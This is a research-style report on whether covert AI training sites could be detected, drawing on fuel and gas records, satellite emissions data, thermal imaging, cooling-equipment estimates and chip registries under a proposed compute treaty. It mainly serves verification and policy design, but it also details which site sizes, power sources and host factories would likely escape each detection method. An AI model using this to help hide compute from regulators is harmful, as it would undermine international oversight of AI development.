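If an operator leaves the electricity grid and burns pipeline gas instead, the pipeline company or local gas utility would measure and bill for 3.3 to 4.1 million cubic feet a day. The gas meter would show the same steady pattern as an electricity meter, because the generators' output has to match the computers' power demand. Among businesses that burn gas for heating, most use peaks in winter, so a customer whose use barely changed with the seasons would stand out.

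A regulator could therefore screen gas customers by how much they use on average and how steadily they use it, much as Parshall proposes for electricity. Factories that need process heat also burn gas steadily, and Parshall studied only electricity records, so it is unclear how many innocent businesses this screen would flag. It would also miss a site that took gas straight from a nearby well, because only the producer would have a record.

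A diesel supplier would have an even clearer clue. Backup generators seldom run and need little fuel, so a customer who takes three or four tankers every day is using generators as a main source of power. The clue is much weaker for a 1,000-chip site, which would need a delivery every three days, as a quarry or haulage firm normally does.

Equipment makers would know who had bought the generators, but one order for 16 MW wouldn't attract attention. The investment bank Jefferies expects makers of behind-the-meter equipment to supply about 46,000 MW a year by 2030, up from about 21,000 MW in 2025, according to Latitude Media's summary of a February 2026 research note. A 16 MW order is less than a thousandth of the 2025 figure. Jefferies also expects data centres to connect to the grid eventually and sell their generators, which would put many used machines on the market. A maker's sales records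 wouldn't show where the used generators had gone.

Maintenance wouldn't help much either. Jefferies says a gas engine can run for 40,000 to 80,000 hours before its first major overhaul. A two-year training run lasts about 17,500 hours, so it could finish before the manufacturer had any reason to send a team for the overhaul.

Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records more broadly, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. An off-grid site also needs generators, switchgear and fuel equipment. Each purchase alone might look ordinary, but a regulator who could search several suppliers' records might notice that chillers, engines and server racks had all been bought for one address where nobody had applied for a grid connection.

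Air permit offices would know about the plant if the operator applied for a permit. Satellite measurements of xAI's turbines imply that they emit about 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh without catalytic controls. At that rate, a 16 MW plant would emit about 144 US tons a year, enough to need a federal operating permit. With good controls, it would emit about 15 tons.

Koopmanschap and Barten's claim is correct about the electricity meter, but it does little to show whether the site would stay hidden from a regulator who can obtain these records. A gas-powered site of 10,000 chips would appear in at least one other company's bills. A 1,000-chip site would too, but its bills would look like those of many other businesses.

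### Measuring the exhaust from space

Satellites can measure a power plant's exhaust without relying on anyone's records. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, measured the exhaust of xAI's Southaven turbines with TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour. Each of its pixels covers about 2 by 4.5 km, which is far too large to show a turbine, but the instrument can measure nitrogen dioxide in the air above.

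A single scan is too noisy to show one plant's plume, so the team took all the clear scans from a two-week period, rotated each one so that the wind blew in the same direction, and averaged them. They then subtracted a map of the area's pollution from before the turbines arrived. When they tested the method on seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys, its readings were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they multiplied the Southaven results by 1.78.

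TEMPO first detected the plant in December 2025, when it was emitting an estimated 530 ± 220 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. Emissions averaged 870 kg an hour after February 2026, about 19 times the 47 kg an hour that the permit for the permanent turbines would allow. Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect emissions of 47 kg an hour.

At 0.93 grams per kWh, a 16 MW site without controls would emit about 15 kg an hour, a third of that undetectable level. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the team divided emissions by the capacity of all the installed turbines, and some weren't running. Even at double the rate, the emissions would be too small to detect. With catalytic controls as good as those in xAI's permit, the site would emit less than 1 kg an hour.

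The same method would probably miss even a much larger site. At 0.93 grams per kWh, reaching 530 kg an hour would take about 570 MW of turbines, enough for roughly 350,000 H100s. Thermal pictures showed at least nine turbines running at Southaven on 31 October 2025, with a likely output of at least 150 MW, but TEMPO didn't detect a plume until December. xAI's consultant said the early turbines had pollution controls, which may explain the delay. The team also knew where the plant was and had measurements from before it opened, whereas a search for an unknown site would have neither.

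TEMPO covers only North America. Elsewhere, researchers can use TROPOMI, a European instrument with global coverage. *Quantifying Indonesia's nitrous oxides (NOx) emissions hotspots using satellite observations* (Gierens, 2026) combined TROPOMI data from 2018 to 2025 and set a final detection limit of 0.11 kg a second, or about 400 kg an hour. That is more than 25 times what the 10,000-chip site would emit.

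Carbon dioxide offers a better chance of detection, since the catalytic controls that remove nitrogen oxides don't remove it. *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system* (Duren, Cusworth and colleagues, 2025) describes Tanager-1, a satellite launched in August 2024 that can pick out plumes with pixels 30 metres across. Its predicted detection limit is about 10,078 to 18,994 kg of carbon dioxide an hour in a light wind and good sunlight. The gas-powered site's emissions would fall just below that range, and the diesel-powered site's would fall within it.

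| Method | Published detection limit, kg an hour | 10,000-chip site, kg an hour | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, carbon dioxide | About 8,000 | 7,600–9,300 | Borderline |
| Tanager-1, carbon dioxide | 10,078–18,994 | 7,600–9,300 (gas) | Narrowly missed |
| Tanager-1, carbon dioxide | 10,078–18,994 | 12,400 (diesel) | Possibly |
| Older satellites, carbon dioxide | About 1.6 million | 7,600–12,400 | No |
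| TROPOMI, nitrogen oxides | About 400 | 15 | No |
| TEMPO, nitrogen oxides | Detected at 530, not at 47 | 15 | No |

A site of 100,000 chips would emit carbon dioxide at a rate at least four times the higher of Tanager-1's two detection limits, so the satellite could detect it if pointed there. Repeated images might also reveal smaller sites, because AI training produces exhaust day and night. If the errors in each image are random, averaging four images would halve the detection limit. This helps to check a suspect building, but it is much harder to do for a whole country.

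Coverage is the main obstacle to a search. Tanager-1 can photograph 250,000 square kilometres a day on average, so it would need about a month to cover the contiguous United States once, even without clouds. Duren and colleagues plan to spend much of the satellite's observing time on places already known for their emissions. Its operator is working to add three more satellites. Europe's first dedicated carbon dioxide monitoring satellite, CO2M, is not expected to launch before late 2027, according to *Quantification of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Geostationary Operational Environmental Satellite* (2026).

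Gas engines may also be detectable by their methane emissions, because some of the methane in natural gas, its main ingredient, passes through them unburned. The 10,000-chip site would burn about 2,700 kg of gas an hour. The Tanager-1 satellite has predicted detection limits of 64 to 126 kg of methane an hour, so 2.4% to 4.6% of the gas would have to escape for it to detect the site. Aircraft can detect 5 to 10 kg an hour, which is less than 0.5% of the fuel, and many gas engines lose more than that. A methane plume would show that gas equipment was there, but not what it was powering. Turbines burn gas more completely and would be harder to find this way.

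A detection limit for heat is harder to state in megawatts, because thermal cameras measure surface temperature and most of the site's heat leaves as warm air and exhaust. Still, 42 MW from a single hectare would be about four times the power of midday sunshine on the same ground. The hottest surfaces would probably stand out at night, but so would those of any other plant that burned as much fuel. An analyst who had a reason to look could count the running generators with a low-flying thermal camera, as was done with xAI's turbines.

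### Factories that make their own electricity

Parshall's remark about the energy balance concerns another kind of hiding place, a refinery, smelter or chemical works that already generates power. A computing site inside one wouldn't need a new generator or gas connection that could raise suspicion, and its exhaust would mix with the factory's.

The 20,000-chip site in Parshall's study would draw 32 MW, so a host that masked it under the one-fifth rule would have to average about 160 MW. Parshall estimates that about fifty American industrial sites use power on that scale and that about half of them supply it from their own generators. The fifty are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, metal smelters, chlorine plants and chip factories. The estimate combines named facilities, federal records of on-site generators and totals for each industry.

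A 10,000-chip site would need a host of only 80 MW. Parshall doesn't count hosts of that size, but their number must be between about fifty and the thousand or so that could hide a 3.3 MW site.

Parshall considers an owner who obtains the 32 MW by selling less surplus electricity or making less of the factory's product. The grid operator meters and pays for exports, so it would see them fall. A smelter that lost a fifth of its electricity would produce less metal, and the drop would appear in production statistics and emissions reports. The owner could instead burn more fuel, which would add 6.6 to 8.1 million cubic feet of gas a day to the fuel bill, or buy more power through the utility's meter.

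These records are most useful when they come from someone other than the owner. The grid operator's export readings and the supplier's gas readings are independent of the factory. The plant's own operator produces the monthly generation report that Parshall cites and could falsify it, but the false figure would have to agree with the other companies' readings. Refineries and steel mills can also burn gas from their own processes, which no outside supplier measures.

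An energy balance also has its own errors. An inspector has to know how efficiently the generators turn fuel into electricity, and the EIA's averages for engines and turbines differ by 23%. Testing the plant's own generators would reduce this uncertainty, but efficiency still varies with load, weather and wear. Many industrial generators also supply steam to the factory, so the inspector has to decide how much of the fuel went into the steam. If these errors left an uncertainty of 5% at a 160 MW host, the inspector could miss 8 MW, enough to run 5,000 H100s.

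The balance is therefore a reasonable check on the case Parshall had in mind, a 32 MW load in one of the country's largest factories, but a weak check on a 1,000-chip site in the same place, because that site would take only 1% of the power. The country has only about fifty of the largest hosts, so a regulator would probably do better to visit them all than to rely on their accounts.

An off-grid site exports no power for a grid operator to meter and has no output for a statistics office to count, and the federal survey of generation leaves it out. Its energy balance consists almost entirely of the fuel it buys. But no factory on the site would explain the fuel, so any record of a large, steady supply is more informative than it would be at a refinery.

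### When a state controls the records

A government that hides its own site can withhold the gas bills, permits, export readings and production statistics. Koopmanschap and Barten's claim is much stronger in this case. A rival government would have only satellites, spies and whatever foreign suppliers could tell it. It couldn't fly low over the site with a methane sensor or a thermal camera.

According to Gierens, the Indonesian government has largely withheld industrial emissions figures, although the law requires large plants to monitor them. Satellite data still revealed 29 large sources of nitrogen oxides across the country, including some that had appeared only in recent years. Finding them took up to eight years of observations, partly because Indonesia is often cloudy. A hidden 10,000-chip site would be far too small to detect this way, and a two-year training run might finish before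 the data were clear enough to reveal a much larger site.

The chips would be even harder to detect by satellite if a factory with its own generators hosted them. Generating 160 MW from gas releases 76,000 to 93,000 kg of carbon dioxide an hour, and another 16 MW would raise that by only a tenth. In Southaven, the team's average still had an error of about 19%, even after they corrected their readings with chimney data from other plants. A foreign analyst could see that the factory was running but couldn't tell that about a tenth of its electricity was going to computers.

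Foreign suppliers might know more, because a state that imports its generators leaves sales records abroad. Those records would not help if the state built its own engines and turbines or took machines from existing power stations.

At a site of 100,000 chips, fuel burning would be much harder to hide, even from foreign observers, because the carbon dioxide emissions would be well above Tanager-1's detection limit. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider a site of that size difficult to conceal, though they don't rule it out. The main exceptions are sites powered by sources that emit no carbon dioxide, such as solar panels, which would cover 14 to 22 square kilometres.

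Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that monitoring off-grid generation as well as the grid could reveal large AI sites. But they point out that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s, so a state might be able to generate that much in secret. Such a reactor would need no pipeline or daily fuel deliveries. At the average efficiency of American nuclear plants, supplying 100,000 H100s and their cooling would still release about 490 MW of heat into the air or water.

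## Finding and measuring data centres from satellites

In August 1958 the CIA analyst Charles Reeves began using a magazine photograph to estimate how much electricity went to secret Soviet factories in the Urals. The factories made plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs, and their output was proportional to the power they used. The photograph showed the regional grid's control room, with a diagram of power stations and transmission lines on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters.

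Reeves had once run a similar control room in Boston. He recognised one hydroelectric station from the way its lines connected and worked outwards from there, according to Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*. He checked each guess against about a hundred Soviet articles, reports from returning prisoners of war and balloon photographs. In April 1959 he estimated that the uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk was supplied with 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and his estimate turned out to be about 10% too high.

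Reeves measured sites whose locations the CIA already knew or suspected. He also relied on the power lines that joined them to a shared network, so a factory with its own generators and no grid connection would not have appeared on the diagram. Analysts who study data centres from satellites don't need those lines, but they are much better at estimating the capacity of a site they have located than at finding one that nobody has declared.

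### Looking for candidates

Epoch AI publishes a census of large AI data centres. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By August 2026, its *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. Its *Methodology* estimates that the census covered 46% of world capacity on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%).

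The team finds most candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and seldom starts from satellite images. When they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the new buildings with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They occasionally find a site by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, they noticed new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

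The census team gives priority to the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so the 54% of capacity outside the census is not a measure of what an operator could hide. The team also warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power. The 46% inside the census doesn't show how well satellites find secret sites, because someone had usually mentioned the listed sites before anyone looked for them.

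Searching a whole country without such tips would be expensive. Free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres across, which is enough to show cleared land and large new buildings, but identifying cooling equipment takes pixels of about 30 centimetres. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial pictures at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, covering the contiguous United States once would cost about $120 million. A searcher without a government's own satellites would have to use the free pictures to decide where to buy sharper ones.

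### From fans to megawatts to chips

Once the team has a location, they check the outside of the building for the features of a large AI data centre: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects it to the grid. A warehouse can be just as big, but it has loading bays and lorries along its sides instead.

Cooling equipment gives the estimate of power. The team first decides what type it is. A cooling tower has a few very large fans and evaporates water, whereas an air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans. From the specifications of hundreds of products, they worked out how much heat each type can remove, based on features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

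- Power for the computers = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment
- Power for the whole site = power for the computers × 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others
- Number of chips = power for the computers ÷ rated power per chip, including its share of the server and network

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building states how much water the towers can circulate, which converts to about 212 MW.

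Estimating the number of chips is less direct because satellite images don't show them. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from records of which company owned which chips at the time, assuming about three months between sale and installation. Its *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of computer power and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site, or about 1.2 kW each. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or only 0.44 kW each. An analyst who got the power right but guessed the wrong chip generation could therefore misjudge the site's computing capacity by a factor of two or three.

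These figures are what a site would use if all its equipment ran at rated power. This method gives about 14.5 MW for 10,000 H100s before cooling, while Koopmanschap and Barten estimate about 10 MW.

Permits can be used to check estimates made from satellite images. An application to run backup generators normally lists their number and size, and their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. The team compared six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Local governments differ in what they publish, especially outside the United States, so an analyst studying a secretive country would have fewer ways to catch a mistake.

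Product specifications suggest the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In practice, its results have fallen between 77% and 118% of figures from other evidence. However, Epoch AI tuned the model using some of the same evidence, so it may be less accurate at an unfamiliar site.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW, which it realised was impossible for a building of that size. A smaller mistake of the same kind might have gone unnoticed. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

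### Cooling at a site with its own power

A data centre that runs on its own gas engines needs about the same chillers as one that buys electricity from a utility, because the computers give off the same heat. An analyst can therefore count the chillers in the same way at either site. The engines release their own heat through exhausts and radiators, so they add little to the cooling load.

Cooling is also a better guide to a site's computing than its generators are. xAI's turbines in Southaven supplied two data centres and some were not running, whereas the chillers around a data hall normally serve only that hall.

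A permanently off-grid site might not have a substation, which is one of the three visual clues. Epoch AI looks for one even at sites that generate their own power, because nearly all of them eventually connect to the grid. But substations are an unreliable clue anyway, since companies in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates often put them inside buildings. An off-grid site would also need generators or a large solar field, which would be visible unless the operator hid them.

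A count of chillers gives only an upper limit on power use, because it doesn't show how fast the fans are turning or how many units are spares. According to the Federation of American Scientists, estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. A verifier could use a range like that to tell a 300 MW site from a 30 MW one, but not to check whether an operator had quietly expanded its capacity by a tenth.

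### Clymer's test

The main evidence that satellites can find data centres without a tip comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, a program that labels sites as data centres or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below that size. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

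They acknowledge that their 10 MW limit for satellite detection, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on this one test. Parshall also writes that satellites can readily detect sites above about 10 MW, but cites their work for this, so it is not independent evidence.

The test can't show exactly where detection fails, because the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give the number of larger sites, and a perfect score means less if there were only a few. If there were ten, a classifier that finds three sites in four on average would still find all ten about once in 18 attempts.

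They don't report a false alarm rate either, and the practicality of a national search would depend on it. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand American commercial buildings, inspectors would have to rule out about 5,900, which is feasible. At one in a hundred, they would have to rule out about 59,000.

The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that analysts may be unable to identify even these from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. It considers automated detection mostly conceptual for now. Clymer's result is a reason for more optimism about recognising a data centre in an image. But searching a country for one is harder, and nothing in the reported results suggests that any site in the sample was disguised.

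### Why smaller sites look ordinary

Koopmanschap and Barten explain the drop in detection by the kind of cooling that each size of site needs.

| Site | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3% of the rest |
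| 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | 3% of all buildings have central chillers |
| 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 MW) | Small packaged units | 43% of all buildings |

A data hall for 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have a row of cooling towers, so the towers can help identify it. A 1,000-chip site uses the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. About 3 per cent of American commercial buildings, or roughly 177,000, have such chillers, so finding one on a roof still leaves many candidates. A 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses air conditioning similar to that of about 2.5 million buildings.

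The type of cooling equipment is a weaker clue at 10 MW than the table implies. Some very large sites, including Stargate Abilene, use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers, so a 10,000-chip site could too. An analyst would then have to rely on the number of chillers. A typical chiller removes about 1 MW of heat, so the 1,000-chip site would need only one, while the 10,000-chip site would need about ten, which would still look odd around a small building.

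The smallest site that satellites can reliably find also depends on heat output rather than computing capacity. At the 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028, a 10 MW data centre would have the capacity of about 23,000 H100s. If the detection limit stays at 10 MW, the computing capacity that an operator could keep below it will more than double.

### Watching construction in Ajman

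A large data centre is easiest to notice during construction. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman with 20 data halls. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with satellite images.

Khazna said it had broken ground by 15 October, and a free satellite image from the day before confirmed this. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", though its schedule also slipped. It had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

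The pictures showed that a company had exaggerated its progress. A verifier would worry more about a company that understated its progress, but the same method works there too, because clearing, foundations, steel, roofing and cooling equipment appear in a predictable order over many months. Before the roof goes on, the floor layout may even show how many rows of computers the building will hold.

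Satellite images of construction are less useful for identifying a building's purpose. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the Ajman site had only two fenced yards and some temporary storage units, with nothing to indicate a data centre. Floor area is also not enough to determine a site's power capacity. Khazna planned 1 kW per square metre at the site, while a hall with 10,000 H100s in 2,000 square metres would need about 5 kW per square metre.

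### Using heat to tell whether a site is running

Ordinary satellite images of a data centre change little once it is built. Cars outside show that people are at work, but not that the computers are on. A thermal camera records heat from the cooling equipment, so it could provide some of the information that a grid meter would supply about a working site.

Until recently, thermal satellite images were too coarse for finding and measuring data centres. Landsat-8's thermal pixels are 100 metres across (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*), so a single pixel covers five times the area of a 2,000 square metre data hall. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, so the same hall would fill about 160 pixels.

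Most claims about what thermal satellite images can reveal about data centres come from SatVu, which sells the images. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu tells investors that heat from chillers and substations reveals when a data centre starts operating. Its example is a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows the cooling systems and substations (SatVu, 2025). The mine is one of the largest data centres in the United States and its location was public, so the image doesn't show how small a site the camera could detect.

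SatVu says a future group of satellites could pass over a place up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. Frequent images would be valuable because a building that stays equally hot at midnight and noon is probably running a steady load. But SatVu has not yet built the group, and clouds block thermal cameras.

Another vendor, SynMax, provides a better example of using thermal evidence to check an operator's schedule. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building at the Vineland Data Center that reportedly started up in October 2025. In March 2026 its cooling equipment was in place, but thermal evidence indicated that it was not operating. SynMax used drone pictures in the review, so the case is stronger evidence for thermal imaging in general than for satellites.

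### Underground and underwater sites

Putting a data centre underground hides the building and most of its equipment, which Clymer's classifier and the cooling model depend on. Rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb several megawatts for months, so at least some of the heat has to come out in air or water. A thermal camera might show a warm outlet, but working mines and tunnels also blow out warm air.

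Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that seismic sensors could pick up vibration from underground cooling machinery. The sensors would have to be near a site already under suspicion, and the operator could dampen the vibration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also cautions that sensors may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. Satellites might still detect the digging, but a data centre built in an existing mine or tunnel would need much less of it.

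A data centre is less likely to be hidden in the sea, but its heat could be hard to detect there. Teague and colleagues studied an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that would draw 150 to 200 MW. At the depth of today's underwater data centres, about 35 metres, currents in most open coastal waters would dilute the heat so much that the surface would warm by less than its natural variation. HotSat-2 wouldn't help detect this warming, because its camera lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to measure sea temperature accurately.

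The cluster would be much easier to notice during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the cluster would need. Radar satellites can track these ships at night and through cloud.

Repairs would also be a serious problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have a fault every half hour, and many common faults need a technician to reseat or clean a part by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it far easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

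### Data centres that resemble other industry

They consider an industrial building the easiest option, because deliveries and staff attract no attention and there is little to build. The large factories in Parshall's study are a good example. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s would need at least 4,000 square metres for the chips and another 1,000 for cooling, and applies the 10 MW rule to conclude that satellites would readily detect the facility. That conclusion is probably too strong for a site inside a refinery or chemical works. These plants already have cooling towers, so the data centre's cooling would look less unusual there than on a small building by itself.

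An analyst who compared older satellite images with recent ones might ask why a refinery had added 32 MW of cooling equipment but nothing that makes or processes fuel. The analyst would need a reason to check that refinery, although only about fifty American sites are the right size.

A building that is plainly a data centre may not be used for AI. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre by its specialised hardware, which is indoors. The cooling, generators and substations outside look much the same whether the computers are running AI, hosting websites or mining bitcoin. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low.

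Thermal images can't distinguish an AI site from the Rockdale Bitcoin mine, since both give off heat day and night. Ownership records help identify the chips at Google's sites, but they would not exist for a secret owner. A regulator with the right to enter could inspect the hardware at every large data centre in the country. A foreign government might know the location and approximate capacity of each one and still be unable to tell which contained AI chips.

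## Tracking the chips instead of the electricity

Satellites can't show whether a building contains AI chips, but chipmakers have records of their sales. Those records are the same whether the buyer runs the chips on grid power, on a private gas plant or inside a refinery. An operator who leaves the grid avoids the electricity meter but still has to obtain thousands of chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for verifying AI agreements and found a chip registry in seven of them and power monitoring in five. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for data centres, because covert sites may be hard to find, distributed training lets many small sites work as one, and only a few companies make the chips.

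### A treaty with a 16-chip limit

Parshall took the 16-chip limit from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

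Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can enter. Chips would count as one group if they share a building, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together on the same job. Parshall's network of 131 small sites would therefore be illegal, even though each site on its own would be within the limit.

Smaller groups of chips could stay unregistered. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and the chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of smaller quantities, and owners would not be allowed to combine or move their chips to avoid the limit.

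To find existing chips, governments would first require owners to declare them, then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Governments could also offer to buy chips, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair. The treaty gives each country 120 days to register everything, but according to an appendix, the smallest groups would take two years. The table shows that schedule and how useful Scher and colleagues think three of their methods would be to foreign verifiers.

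| H100-equivalents | Target for registration | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Supply-chain records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | 4 months | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |
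| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

For domestic authorities, the researchers rate power monitoring as only somewhat useful even for the largest sites, and supply-chain records as only somewhat useful for groups of 100 or fewer. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tested them.

Inspectors could measure power use at declared sites and look for undeclared ones by investigating places with unusually high consumption. They might also visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had converted it into a data centre.

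Private power weakens only the grid search. Scher and colleagues expect large sites to need transmission lines that satellites can see, but a site beside its own gas plant doesn't need them. They rate power monitoring higher for foreign verifiers than for domestic ones, and note that governments can share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. That rating seems too optimistic when a government is hiding a site and controls the utility. Still, the plan would lose little without the grid search, because it also uses satellites and sales records for every size of site where it uses power data.

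### From the factory to the scrapyard

New chips should be easier to track than old ones because their production depends on few companies. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three makers of that memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only ASML builds the lithography machines that print the most advanced processors.

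Inspectors would therefore have to watch at most a few dozen factories, compared with about 20 million commercial electricity meters in the United States alone. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues point out that the island already accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

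*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a registry in which makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of a chip. Combined with the rules in the draft treaty, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity, either digital or marked on the chip. Inspectors monitor production from the processor and memory through to testing, packaging and assembly.
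2. Each seller reports the buyer, so the record continues through distributors and server makers.
3. Anyone who wants to move chips covered by the treaty gives at least 14 days' notice and waits for approval. Inspectors can watch the move, and for international transfers both countries agree on the route and confirm receipt.
4. The country where the chips arrive adds their location, type, number, serial numbers and network links to its register. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
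5. If a chip fails, it stays on the register as a working chip. Otherwise an operator could report good chips as broken and take them elsewhere.
6. Inspectors supervise the chip's destruction and issue a certificate. Nobody can salvage or resell its parts without permission.

Tracking chips allows a check much like an energy balance. The number of chips made should equal the total number at declared sites, in transit, destroyed, or in small exempt groups. A gap suggests that chips are missing. The exempt groups make the check less exact, because a missing chip might be legally held in a university laboratory.

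Chips in transit are another weak point. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were in operation, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. The other four million or so were in transit or awaiting installation. Inspectors would also need to check scrapped chips carefully. If 5% of the 20 million failed each year, they would have to confirm the destruction of a million H100-equivalents.

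### Who owns 20 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the closest thing to a public registry. It estimates chip ownership from company accounts, analysts' research and press reports. Koopmanschap and Barten used it to calculate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have a known corporate owner.

The figures described as chips are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about five million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which is consistent with a total of 20 million. The number of physical chips is different. For example, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 852,000 H100s.

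Epoch AI's estimates for individual companies add up to the same 15.7 million:

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese customers, through legal channels | 1.12 |
| All other owners | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's compute capacity, up from 63% in early 2024. If ownership keeps concentrating, a registry could cover most of that capacity by dealing with a handful of companies.

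Most of the 3.36 million in the last category probably belongs to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies may own the majority. It also lists government-backed projects outside the United States and companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site.

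The limit is too high to rule out any site discussed so far. A million H100-equivalents could fill ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000. The two-year training run that Parshall studied needs only about 2,000, or 0.01% of the world total, so a registry would have to be almost perfectly complete to rule it out.

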